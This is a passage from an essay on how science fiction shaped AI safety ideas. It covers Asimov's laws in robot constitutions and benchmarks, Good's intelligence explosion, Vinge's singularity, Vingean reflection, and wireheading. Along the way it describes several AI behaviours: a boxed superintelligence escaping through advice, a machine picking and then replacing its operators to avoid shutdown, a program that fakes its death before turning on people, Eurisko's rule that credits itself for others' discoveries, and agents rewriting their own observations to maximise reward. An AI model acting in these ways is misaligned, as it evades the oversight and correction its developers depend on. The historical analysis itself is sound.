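Taken literally, the recital makes little sense. The Second and Third Laws tell a robot to obey orders and protect itself, and nobody wanted to tell manufacturers to do either. The Parliament meant that responsibility lies with people, as Murphy and Woods had argued. It did not need Asimov for that, because European law had held producers liable for defective products since 1985. The code of conduct for engineers annexed to the resolution includes a principle of doing no harm, but lists it with beneficence,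 autonomy and justice, the other three of the standard four principles of medical ethics. When the European Union passed binding rules in the AI Act of 2024, it put the duties on the companies that provide and use AI systems and did not mention Asimov.

The resolution names Asimov, so it certainly passes the tests of time and access, but the rival sources account for every part of it that had consequences. It uses the laws as an illustration, and also mentions Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague to introduce its subject. Brown considered similar plans for a South Korean charter on human–robot ethics in 2012, and thought the whole discussion would have happened without Asimov, though his laws had shaped it.

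### From the First Law to robot constitutions

A few researchers have tried to build something from the laws. In a 1994 paper called "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)", Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni worked on "softbots", programs that carry out a user's requests on a computer system. A softbot asked to free some disk space may delete files that matter, since nothing in the request tells it not to. Weld and Etzioni gave the planning program two kinds of constraint. One forbids any plan that disturbs a stated condition, such as the existence of a file that has not been backed up. The other allows the disturbance if the program restores the condition afterwards. They did not try to define harm in general and left the user to list what must not change. Their constraints partly remedy Wiener's problem. The First Law supplied the paper's title and the challenge, but the method came from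 existing work on planning.

Thirty years later, Google DeepMind wrote its own version of the laws for real robots. Its *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024) introduced AutoRT, a system for collecting training data. A vision-language model describes the view from a robot's camera, a language model proposes tasks, and a filter screens them before any robot moves. The filter uses a "Robot Constitution", which OODA Loop describes as a set of "safety-focused prompts" inspired by the Three Laws. Over seven months the system ran on up to 20 robots at once in office buildings and collected 77,000 trials. As further safeguards, the robots stopped if the force on their joints passed a limit, and a person with an off switch kept them in sight.

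The constitution in the AutoRT paper (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) opens with three "foundational" rules adapted from Asimov almost clause by clause, with two changes. The rule against injuring people omits the clause about inaction, because a one-armed office robot can prevent very little harm and the clause might give it reasons to interfere. Self-protection ranks above obedience, because people were more likely to ask the robots to do something that would break them than the robots were to put their own safety first. More practical rules follow, such as leaving people, animals and sharp objects alone and not attempting tasks that need two arms.

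Asimov had already tried out the first of these changes. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), some robots lack the inaction clause, and Susan Calvin points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight over a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. AutoRT's robots were too limited for that to matter, but it might matter for a more capable robot with the same rule. Under the new ranking, the robot in "The Bicentennial Man" could refuse an order to dismantle itself, and Speedy would have stayed away from the selenium.

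This is the strongest case for Asimov's influence on a working system. The laws came first, the designers named them in a document from the time, and the two texts share their structure, much of their phrasing and their way of settling conflicts. The evidence that Asimov changed the result is weaker. An engineer who had never heard of him would also have told an office robot not to hurt anyone, and the rules about knives and living things, which probably filtered out most of the bad tasks, did not come from him. Asimov inspired the constitution's opening and perhaps the idea of writing one, though Anthropic had already trained language models on a written "constitution" in 2022.

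DeepMind's researchers then asked whether a machine could write better rules than people. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ASIMOV Benchmark, built from pictures of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. Text and image generators turned this material into about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, which are used to test whether a model's judgment of what a robot should do agrees with human preferences. The researchers also had models generate constitutions from real-world data and automatically amend rules that were too blunt. For example, a rule against handing anyone a knife might gain an exception for a cook who asks for one. Asimov built his plots in much the same way, by finding a case in which a sensible rule gives the wrong answer, but he kept the rule unchanged and had his characters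 deal with the consequences.

The best result with a generated constitution was an alignment rate of 84.3%, ahead of models with no constitution and of models using constitutions that people had written. The abstract gives neither the margins nor a separate score for Asimov's laws, so the figure does not show by how much, if at all, a machine improved on the laws of 1942. Still, about one judgment in six was wrong with the best constitution. The generated rules may also have had an advantage, if they came from the same kind of data as the test. Sermanet and colleagues argue for written constitutions on another ground as well, that people can read and change them, which is hard to do with habits buried in a network's weights. (Some of the same researchers later made a separate test out of science fiction plots, SciFi-Benchmark.)

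### Benchmarks with Asimov's name on them

Another test that borrows from Asimov measures whether AI agents that judge a situation correctly also act correctly in it. AGENTSAFE (2025) puts agents in control of simulated robots and gives them 8,100 hazardous instructions, sorted by the Three Laws. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such tests, the agents systematically failed to turn their recognition of a hazard into a safe plan, and even models that perceived the scene well refused almost nothing. This is close to what Anissimov had said about statements and minds. But AGENTSAFE uses the laws only to sort its instructions, and agents also refused only 5–10% of hazardous instructions in SafeAgentBench, which sorts household dangers into ten physical types instead.

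DeepMind announced a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, on 30 July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents it as a test of the reasoning model that supervises a robot, while a second model turns instructions into movement. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists four abilities that it measures:

- refusing tasks that break operating limits
- stepping in, for instance with a protective stop, when hardware fails or a person comes too close
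- keeping the movement model away from tasks that are impossible or unlike anything in its training
- asking a person for help when an instruction or a scene is unclear

In the same release, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that DeepMind's new supervising model halts a humanoid robot when someone is near and lets it resume only when the area is clear. The gains they claim are on two other tests, one of following safety instructions and one of detecting people, and these are the company's own results.

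The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* called naming a robot-safety benchmark after Asimov "on the nose". The benchmark takes little from him besides the name. Protective stops overlap with the First Law, but industrial robots already had them under ordinary safety standards. Refusing tasks outside set limits is much narrower than the exceptions to the Second Law. The other two abilities have no counterpart in the laws, which assume that a robot knows what it can do and what its orders mean. In "Runaround", for example, a robot with the fourth ability would have returned to base and asked Donovan how urgently he needed the selenium.

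## From science fiction to the intelligence explosion and the singularity

Asimov's robots are safe because their makers built them that way. If a machine could design its own successor, people might not be the makers for long. The British statistician I. J. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and Vernor Vinge, an American novelist and professor, called it the Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky read a page of Vinge at sixteen and decided to spend his life working on the Singularity. Good mentioned a science fiction story, Vinge wrote science fiction, and Yudkowsky found the idea in a science fiction book. These three facts support quite different claims, so together they don't show a single line of descent from the pulp magazines to AI safety.

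### Good's argument and its earlier versions

Good (1916–2009) worked with Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War, and the two talked about thinking machines. His argument is best known from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where it takes a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any man, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
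2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

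The fourth step does not follow from the other three. Good compared the machine with one man, but it takes an industry to produce computers, and a machine cleverer than any single engineer might still make slower progress than thousands of engineers with factories. Each improvement might also be harder to find than the one before. Good spent more effort on whether anyone would build such a machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if people could build a machine that intelligent, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price.

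Good had been making the argument for years. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he imagined a machine costing perhaps $100 million that could start designing a better one. At that point, he said, an "explosion" would clearly occur. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so people might go very quickly from having no good machine to having a great many. He said that whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

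Three years later, Good described a route to the explosion in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). The hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but a little more money would then pay for a baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it about its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In a note to the word "explosive", he cited the IBM lecture and a book review he had published in 1951.

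### What Good said about science fiction

In the 1965 paper, just after the condition that the machine be docile, Good writes, "It is curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction." The point is mainly the intelligence explosion, though he may also have meant the condition attached to it. Although the sentence on its own seems to be about control, Good goes straight on to a story about an obstacle to machines' designing better machines. He then cites Bowden's remark as evidence that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

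Good describes a story, without giving its title or author, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to be put out of a job. He answers that the machine could instead improve itself gradually "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

He had raised the same objection in the 1962 essay without mentioning a story. He wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and he gave the same answer, that people could let it improve itself, for example by becoming larger. Perhaps he already had the story in mind and left it out, or perhaps he thought of the objection himself and later came across a story that contained it. He had time to find one, since he finished the first draft of the later paper in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964. Neither possibility makes the story the source of his idea of an intelligence explosion,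 which he had described to IBM in 1958 without referring to fiction.

Good's remark shows that he read some science fiction, or at least knew what was in it, and that he thought the genre had the idea. But he is only reporting a parallel. To show where the explosion comes from, he cites three of his own works. That isn't conclusive, because scientists seldom cite magazine stories, and Good may have taken something from a genre he said was sometimes worth taking seriously. However, he had just praised science fiction in print, so he could easily have mentioned its influence and had no obvious reason to hide it.

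Nobody is known to have identified the story. One candidate is "The Last Evolution" by John W. Campbell, later Asimov's editor, which *Amazing Stories* printed in August 1932, when Good was fifteen. In it, machines build better machines until their descendants are beings of pure force. lukeprog's timeline of early arguments lists it only as a comparison with Butler's letter of 1863 and doesn't connect it with Good. The story fits Good's general idea, but not his detail of a machine that refuses to build a better one in order to keep its job. Campbell's narrator is a machine that helped to create its superiors, calls its own type inefficient, and accepts that it will soon be gone. Good's detail suggests a very different story, probably a comic one. That Good read Campbell's story is only a conjecture, and it is probably not the one he describes.

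Other writers also imagined machines that design better machines. In Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), each great computer designs and builds a more capable successor, but a generation lasts a million years or more, so there is no intelligence explosion. If several authors had the idea, Good could have met it in any of their stories, or thought of it himself and then recognised it in theirs.

The words "explosion" and "critical size" come from the physics of Szilard's chain reaction, which suggests a source outside fiction. Turing had used the same comparison in his 1950 paper on the imitation game. He suggested that most minds are like an atomic pile below the critical size, because an idea from outside produces less than one idea in reply. A few are "super-critical", so that one idea leads to a whole theory, and Turing asked whether a machine could be made super-critical. Good cites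 this paper in the first note of his 1962 essay, and he knew Turing. Turing was writing about ideas that produce ideas, so Good still had to extend the comparison to machines that produce machines. But the shared image is a closer match than anything in "The Last Evolution", and Good certainly had access to it.

Others came close to the argument at about the same time. lukeprog quotes John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to design the first stored-program computers, as saying in 1949 that above a critical size, the process of automata building automata could become "explosive", with each producing others more complex than itself. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch said in 1952 that a machine able to copy itself and learn could make others better adapted than it was. Within about a year of Good's remark, the argument appeared in a popular magazine. Scientific American's *A Veiled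 Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints a passage from Marvin Minsky's September 1966 article, in which he says that a program could work on improving itself if it had a model of its own workings and could recognise improvements.

Good therefore probably did not need science fiction to come up with the idea of an intelligence explosion. His influence on science fiction is easier to document, since Stanley Kubrick later took him on as an adviser for *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

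### The story Vinge could not write

Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and later computer science at San Diego State University. One of his first published stories, "Bookworm, Run!", appeared in March 1966 in Campbell's magazine *Analog* (formerly *Astounding*). In the story, a laboratory has linked a chimpanzee's brain to a computer, and the chimpanzee escapes. In a note printed with the story in his collection *True Names... and Other Dangers* (1987), Vinge says he never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human being to get the same treatment. He did once try something similar, and Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

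Campbell presumably reasoned that a writer can make a character stronger or richer than himself just by saying so, but can only show a character thinking better than he does by supplying the better thoughts. If the writer could do that, the character would not be cleverer than he is. A writer can spend a month on a remark that the character makes in a second, but this imitates speed and a good memory better than it imitates deeper understanding. Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or present them as children or in disguise.

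Vinge also drew a broader conclusion from "Bookworm, Run!", where extrapolating a technology had led him to something he couldn't describe. He concluded that forecasters would have the same trouble as novelists. Once minds greater than ours exist, he wrote in the note, history reaches "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond our understanding. He had already used the word in a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, which compared this moment to the centre of a black hole. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving properly, as 1/*x* does at zero. Vinge was a mathematician, so he could have taken the word from there rather than from an earlier prediction.

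The link between fiction and idea is unusual here because the story that mattered was one Vinge failed to write. The evidence for it is his own recollection. Campbell died in 1971, so Vinge was describing the letter at least sixteen years after he received it, and he quotes only its opening. By then he had a theory that the letter illustrated well, and people are more likely to remember a letter that fits their theory. In the account's favour, it credits Campbell with seeing the difficulty first, which doesn't flatter Vinge, and Vinge's novels work around the same difficulty. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people who have skipped over the crucial years find everyone else gone and can only guess what happened. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), superhuman minds can exist only in the outer parts of the galaxy, so the rest can be populated by characters readers can understand.

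### The 1993 essay

Vinge gave the argument its best-known form at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, and published a slightly changed version as *Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, from networks together with their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biology. Such intelligence would then speed up progress, including progress towards still greater intelligence.

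Vinge suggests that science fiction writers may have been the first to feel the effects of the approaching singularity. Those who tried to work out what technology would do came up against "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest inventions millions of years in the future, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. He calls this a symptom and expects people in other creative fields to notice it too.

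The writers' difficulty is weak evidence about the future. A novelist needs to imagine daily life in 2100 in detail, but a forecaster may only want to know whether humans will still exist. Someone who plays chess against a much stronger program can't predict its moves, but she can predict that she will lose. Vinge himself predicts a good deal about life after the Singularity, including the possible extinction of the human race. The writers' difficulty does support the narrower claim that nobody should trust a detailed story about what a superhuman mind will do.

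Vinge names mathematicians as his predecessors. He cites Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 recollection of a conversation with his friend and colleague John von Neumann about accelerating technology and its approach to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge notes that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress, not the superhuman minds that Vinge considers essential to the Singularity. He credits Good with the core idea of runaway machine intelligence, but his quotation from Good stops just before the remark about science fiction and resumes with a sentence from Good's conclusions, some 45 pages later. Vinge may only have been saving space, but readers of the best-known essay on the Singularity, by a science fiction writer, did not learn from it that Good had recommended taking science fiction seriously.

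The 1993 essay is also the earliest work in which Vinge is known to have cited Good. He did not cite him in the *Omni* column or in the 1987 note, where he argued from the experience of writing stories. Vinge may have read Good earlier and not said so. But "Bookworm, Run!" shows no visible influence from Good, since it came out within months of Good's paper and is about improving an animal, not about a machine that designs machines. It seems more likely that Vinge came to the problem through fiction and later cited Good as someone who had reached it before him.

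Vinge then attacks a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler, who accepted that superhuman machines were coming but thought people could confine them and examine their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a period of years, he argues, you could surely find a way to escape. At that ratio, ten years of your time is about five minutes of theirs. And this is only what he calls weak superhumanity, a human mind running fast. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, and he doubts that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight.

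However, a prisoner with no way of affecting the outside could think forever without getting out. The original version of the essay, which lukeprog quotes, deals with this better, because there the prisoner escapes by offering "helpful advice" that incidentally sets him free. The masters built the machine for its advice and have to act on some of it. They could act only on answers they could check, but then they would get much less from the machine than a rival who took more risks.

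Vinge uses the same point about competition to argue against building rules into the machine. Rules strict enough to work would make it clearly less able than machines without them, so people would develop the more dangerous machines without rules. He called such rules Asimov's Laws in the symposium version, but the magazine version leaves Asimov out.

According to Vinge, Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. This is roughly fair to the 1965 paper, but not to Good's work as a whole. Even in 1965, Good said that the human race might become redundant, and he was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. In a 1970 paper that lukeprog quotes, he explained why people could not rely on switching the machine off. It could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Then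 it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. Vinge's prisoner uses much the same method twenty-three years later, but nothing shows that Vinge had read the 1970 paper.

### Page 47

On 7 September 1998 Yudkowsky, who was nearly nineteen, sent a mailing list a long message titled *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998). He had grown up, he wrote, with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a journalist's 1990 book about scientists who wanted to freeze the dead, settle space and copy minds into computers. He wanted to explore the galaxy and, as an uploaded mind, walk through his favourite science fiction and fantasy worlds. Then he borrowed Vinge's collection from a library. He quotes a sentence from the second paragraph of page 47, about human history reaching a kind of singularity.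 He first thought "Yes, he's right", and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

The sentence on page 47 comes from Vinge's nonfiction note to "Bookworm, Run!", where he also tells the story of Campbell's letter. A paragraph of argument in Vinge's own voice persuaded Yudkowsky, and it could have done so in a magazine column. But he found it in a book he had picked up for the stories as a young science fiction reader, and it was about what Vinge had learned from writing a story.

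The account passes most of the tests more easily than Szilard's or Minsky's. Yudkowsky wrote it about two years after the event, rather than thirty or fifty, and gave a checkable page number. He mostly reports two thoughts, and people remember thoughts more reliably than causes. His conduct also changed at once. Within months, he had published the essay "Staring into the Singularity" (1996), which takes its subject and key term from Vinge, and in 2000 he helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A bright teenager on those mailing lists would probably have met the idea soon anyway, and might have been just as excited. But *Great Mambo Chicken* had already introduced him to the immortality and the computers and, by his own account, had not given him the idea.

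"Staring into the Singularity" opens with a calculation that isn't in Vinge's note. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years because researchers put in two years of work. Now let the researchers be programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. After it they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4

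On this reckoning, speed becomes infinite four years after machines match human researchers. Real machines would meet physical limits long before that, and the calculation assumes that chip factories and experiments speed up along with the thinking, and that no doubling is harder than the last. If each doubling instead takes *r* times as much work as the one before, the total is 4/(2 − *r*) years, as long as *r* is less than 2. With *r* = 1.5, the total is eight years. With *r* = 2, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, so each doubling takes two years and there is no singularity. Good's fourth step also depends on the unknown *r*. Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which opens by quoting Good's paragraph, is largely about the possible returns on this kind of reinvestment.

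By 1998 he thought "large chunks" of the 1996 essay were wrong. In 1996 he had been sure that the superhuman minds, which he called Powers, would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one. In 1998 he was still sure they would be ethical, but no longer sure this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms, since simple efficiency might require it. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity would still hardly change if the probabilities of such outcomes varied between 0% and 90%.

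He gave that up as well over the next few years. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he treated a machine's goodwill as something its designers had to bring about, and he later abandoned the belief that great intelligence leads to good ethics by itself. He marked "Staring into the Singularity" obsolete on his website. In a 2007 essay, he separated Vinge's claim that the future becomes unpredictable from Good's claim that intelligent machines could design more intelligent ones, and warned against mixing them up. His work on AI safety has depended much more on Good's claim. Vinge's page gave Yudkowsky his vocation, but he did not get from it the idea that the machines' aims would be the problem, and he rejected or revised most of his early beliefs about the subject.

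One of Vinge's novels might have told him. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, researchers wake an ancient superintelligence, the Blight, which goes on to enslave or destroy whole civilisations. In 2012, a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong wondered whether Yudkowsky would have arrived at the idea of friendly AI several years earlier if he had met the Singularity in that novel and not in *True Names*. This is a fair use of the test of difference made, but there is some evidence against it. "Powers" is the name of the superhuman beings in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. If Yudkowsky took the word from the novel, he had read about the Blight by 1998 and still expected the Powers to be ethical. (He could also have picked the word up from other people on the mailing lists.)

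### Vingean reflection

An AI system about to build a more capable successor is in much the same position as the writer Campbell turned down. If it could work out everything the successor would do, it would hardly need one, so it has to decide on general grounds whether to trust the successor. *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 technical report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), named this problem after Vinge.

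They studied it with simple mathematical agents that act only on proof:

1. The agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system *T*, that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses *T*.
3. It can't predict the successor's actions. It knows only that the successor will have proved each of them safe.
4. To approve the successor, it must therefore get from "*T* proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", whatever the action is.

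The fourth step fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If *T* can prove the statement "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* can already prove *P*. So a system that could prove that statement for every *P* could prove anything, including false statements such as 0 = 1. A consistent agent of this kind therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even though it follows that reasoning itself.

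The agent could use a stronger proof system than its successor's, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But then each generation has to use a weaker system than its parent did, even though the machines are supposed to be improving, and after enough generations the system can't be weakened any further.

Loosening the rule causes the opposite problem. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button, and each day it can either press it or leave the job to its later self. If it fully trusts its later self to get the button pressed, it can conclude that it is safe to wait until tomorrow. It reasons the same way every day, so it never presses the button. A good theory would let an agent trust its successors enough to build them, but not so much that it leaves everything to them. Fallenstein and Soares described partial solutions and considered the problem open.

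AI developers today judge a new model by testing it rather than proving theorems about it, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle for them. Their difficulty is closer to Vinge's original one, since tests on tasks people can check may reveal little about how a system behaves on tasks they can't check.

The mathematics comes from Löb and from earlier work on self-modifying agents by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Vinge supplied the name and a clear informal statement of the problem. He may also have contributed indirectly, because the researcher who started this line of work at the institute was the one who had read page 47.

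| Test | A story and Good's explosion | Campbell's letter and Vinge's singularity | Vinge's note and Yudkowsky's choice of work | Vinge's essay and Vingean reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in time | Unknown, because nobody has identified the story | Passes: the letter came by 1971, the *Omni* column in 1983 | Passes: 1987 and 1996 | Passes: 1993 and 2015 |
| Access | Good knew the story by 1964, but the idea is older | Passes, if Vinge remembered the letter correctly | Passes: he gives the page | Passes: the report's title refers to Vinge |
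| Specific resemblance | Partial: the machine in the story refuses to start the process | Close: a lesser mind can't portray or predict a greater one | Very close: he took over the term and the claim | Close for the problem, none for the mathematics |
| Rival sources | Strong: Turing, von Neumann | Moderate: von Neumann, Good | Weak in his own reading, stronger on the mailing lists | Strong: Löb, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff |
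| Record made at the time | None | None known: a recollection of 1987 | Good: an essay within months, an account within about two years | The report itself |
| Difference made | None visible | Probable, in how he wrote and what he predicted | Large | Small |
| Relation | Illustration | Probably inspiration, by writing fiction | Inspiration, by an author's note | Naming |

### How Vinge became a professor in a history of AI risk

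In a March 2012 LessWrong post, Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog), who was then running the Singularity Institute, gave a short history of efforts to deal with AI risk. The post described Vinge as a novelist. The commenter who had brought up *A Fire Upon the Deep* wanted Vinge to get more credit and noted that in 1993 he had also been a professor of computer science. The commenter asked Muehlhauser to add the academic title because many people apparently dismissed AI risk as "straight out of science fiction" and the title might help a lot. Muehlhauser replied that he had updated the text.

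The addition was true, and an introduction to Vinge's NASA symposium paper might well mention that he was a professor. But the commenter asked for it because of its effect on readers, and someone who sees only the finished post can't know that. The addition also draws attention away from Vinge's fiction writing, where the idea came from. He worked it out as a writer with a story he couldn't sell, and Yudkowsky read it in a paperback of Vinge's stories.

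Muehlhauser's institute, the Singularity Institute, distanced itself from science fiction. In an overview of its work, it said that it was interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling", and called robot rebellions the stuff of science fiction.

However, Muehlhauser openly included fiction in the timeline he posted later that month, giving novels and stories their own entries among the papers. For example, he credits Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) with an early version of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. In the novel, a program that has spread through other people's computers fakes its death so it can grow in secret and later turn on people.

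## Names taken from fiction: wireheading, Roko's basilisk and the shoggoth

AI safety researchers have taken several labels from fiction. They call a machine's tampering with its own reward "wireheading", call an argument about punishment by a future AI "Roko's basilisk", and draw the model underneath a chatbot as a "shoggoth". People can borrow a word without the idea it stood for, or have an idea for years before they find a word for it, so the history of the word and the history of the idea need separate evidence.

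### The rats behind the word

James Olds and Peter Milner began their experiments at McGill University in Montreal in 1953. By Olds's account, reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*, they planned to explore a part of the midbrain that controls sleep. A group at Yale had just found places in the brain where electrical stimulation made an animal avoid whatever had triggered it. Olds and Milner wanted to know whether an animal might seek stimulation elsewhere in the brain. Their electrodes sometimes missed their targets, which turned out to be lucky.

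The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999) describes the discovery. Olds was using a hand-held button to give a rat in an open field quarter-second bursts of current, and he noticed that the rat kept returning to wherever it had received the last one.

A rat might return to a place for many reasons, so Olds and Milner moved to a stricter test. Their 1954 paper, *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reports experiments in which a rat in a box could press a lever to send a brief current through an electrode in its brain, with no food or other reward. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the forebrain, pressed repeatedly and soon stopped when the experimenters switched off the current. As NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains, the two men inferred that the stimulation was rewarding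 in itself, because nothing else could account for the pressing and the stimulation worked about as well as natural rewards.

The effect depended on the electrode's position. In another early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats stimulated themselves at 36 of the points, avoided stimulation at 11, and did neither at the other 29. At the best points, some of Olds's rats pressed the lever for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

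The 1954 experiments did not show rats starving to death, though people often add this detail. In 1965, however, Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation, and some chose stimulation until they were starving. It's also uncertain whether the rats felt pleasure. Some neuroscientists, such as Kent Berridge, have argued that this kind of stimulation can make an animal want more of it without enjoying it much.

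### How "wirehead" reached machines

In Larry Niven's science fiction, a wirehead is someone who has had a wire implanted in the pleasure centre of the brain and lives for the pleasure the current gives. The practice appears in his novella "Death by Ecstasy", which *Galaxy* printed in January 1969 as "The Organleggers". In the story, a detective's friend is found dead in a locked apartment with a transformer plugged into his head. He seems to have starved while enjoying the current, but the detective suspects murder. Niven based the science on laboratory experiments with rats, which his stories mention.

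The word "wirehead" is harder to date than the practice. Many people credit it to Niven's 1969 novella. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, which traces words to their first known appearance in print, dates "organlegging", Niven's word for trade in stolen organs, to 1969, but does not list "wirehead" among its words from 1969 to 1974. This is weak evidence, since the dictionary describes itself as a work in progress. Still, the novella's date can't be taken as the word's without a quotation showing that the word appears in it.

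Programmers picked the word up early and changed its meaning. The Jargon File, an online glossary of their slang, defines *wirehead* as a hardware hacker or an expert in local networks, and gives its probable origin as science fiction slang for a brain-stimulation addict. Its entry on *science-fiction fandom* adds that most hackers read the genre avidly, so they could easily have come across Niven's word. The two meanings have only wires in common, which shows that a word borrowed from fiction can keep very little of its original meaning.

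The problem that AI researchers now call wireheading appeared in programs before it had that name. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned partly by adjusting the value it gave each position to match the value it gave positions a few moves later. A program that gave every position the same value would match perfectly but play badly. Samuel made this less likely by fixing the weight the program gave to having more pieces, so that it could not learn to ignore that advantage. He published this in 1959, ten years before Niven's novella.

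Douglas Lenat came across a much clearer case in Eurisko, a program that wrote and revised its own rules of thumb. Eurisko scored each rule's worth, raising the score when the rule helped produce valuable discoveries. In a 1983 article, Lenat described a new rule that had quickly reached nearly the highest possible score. He and his colleagues watched it closely and found that whenever another rule made a good discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers.

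The rule had raised the score meant to measure useful work without doing any useful work. Lenat found this hard to prevent because the rules could alter any part of Eurisko, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rules could not change it. He treated the problem as a bug and is not known to have connected it with Niven.

Nobody seems to have established who first called such behaviour wireheading. Yudkowsky used the term in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 for one of the ways a machine's goals might go wrong, but people on the same mailing lists as him may have used it earlier.

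### The delusion box

In "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the idea precise. They imagined very capable agents that can rewrite their own inputs, using what Ring and Orseau called a delusion box. The agents' code is also part of the world, so events there can change or destroy it.

The delusion box sits between the world and the agent. The world produces an observation *o*, and the agent receives *d*(*o*), where *d* is any function the agent chooses. If *d* leaves observations unchanged, the agent sees the world as it is. An agent whose reward depends on what it sees can choose a *d* that turns every observation into the one with the highest reward.

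As an invented example, suppose that reward runs from 0 to 1 per step and that honest work yields 0.7 on average. Setting up the box takes 10 steps without reward, and every step after that yields 1. Over *N* steps, honest work yields 0.7*N* and delusion yields *N* − 10, so delusion yields more once *N* is above about 33. An agent that plans 30 steps ahead keeps working, but one that plans 100 steps ahead sets up the box, because it would get 90 instead of 70. As with misspecified goals in general, the more capable planner serves its makers less well.

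Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of agent, each with access to a "delusion box" that let it rewrite its own observations. The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to maximise its reward. An agent with a fixed goal also uses it if it judges success by its observations, and an agent built to predict its observations uses it to make them trivially easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent has no use for permanent delusion, because it would learn nothing from inputs it had written itself.

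Whether an agent wireheads depends on what it is trying to maximise. A cleaning robot that judges plans by its current goal of a clean room would reject a plan to fake its camera images, because it could foresee that the room would still be dirty. Similarly, most people who read Niven do not want a wire in the head, although they accept that they would love it once they had it. It is difficult to build a machine that reliably judges plans this way, because developers train it with signals it can observe.

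Alex Turner, an AI researcher, raised a more basic objection in "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target" (2022). In training, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. It doesn't follow that the trained system thinks about reward or wants it. A system that has never come across a way to tamper with its reward has had no reinforcement for doing so. Olds's rat, for example, showed no interest in the current until Olds had given it some. But unlike the rat, a system that understands how its developers train it could think of tampering before trying it.

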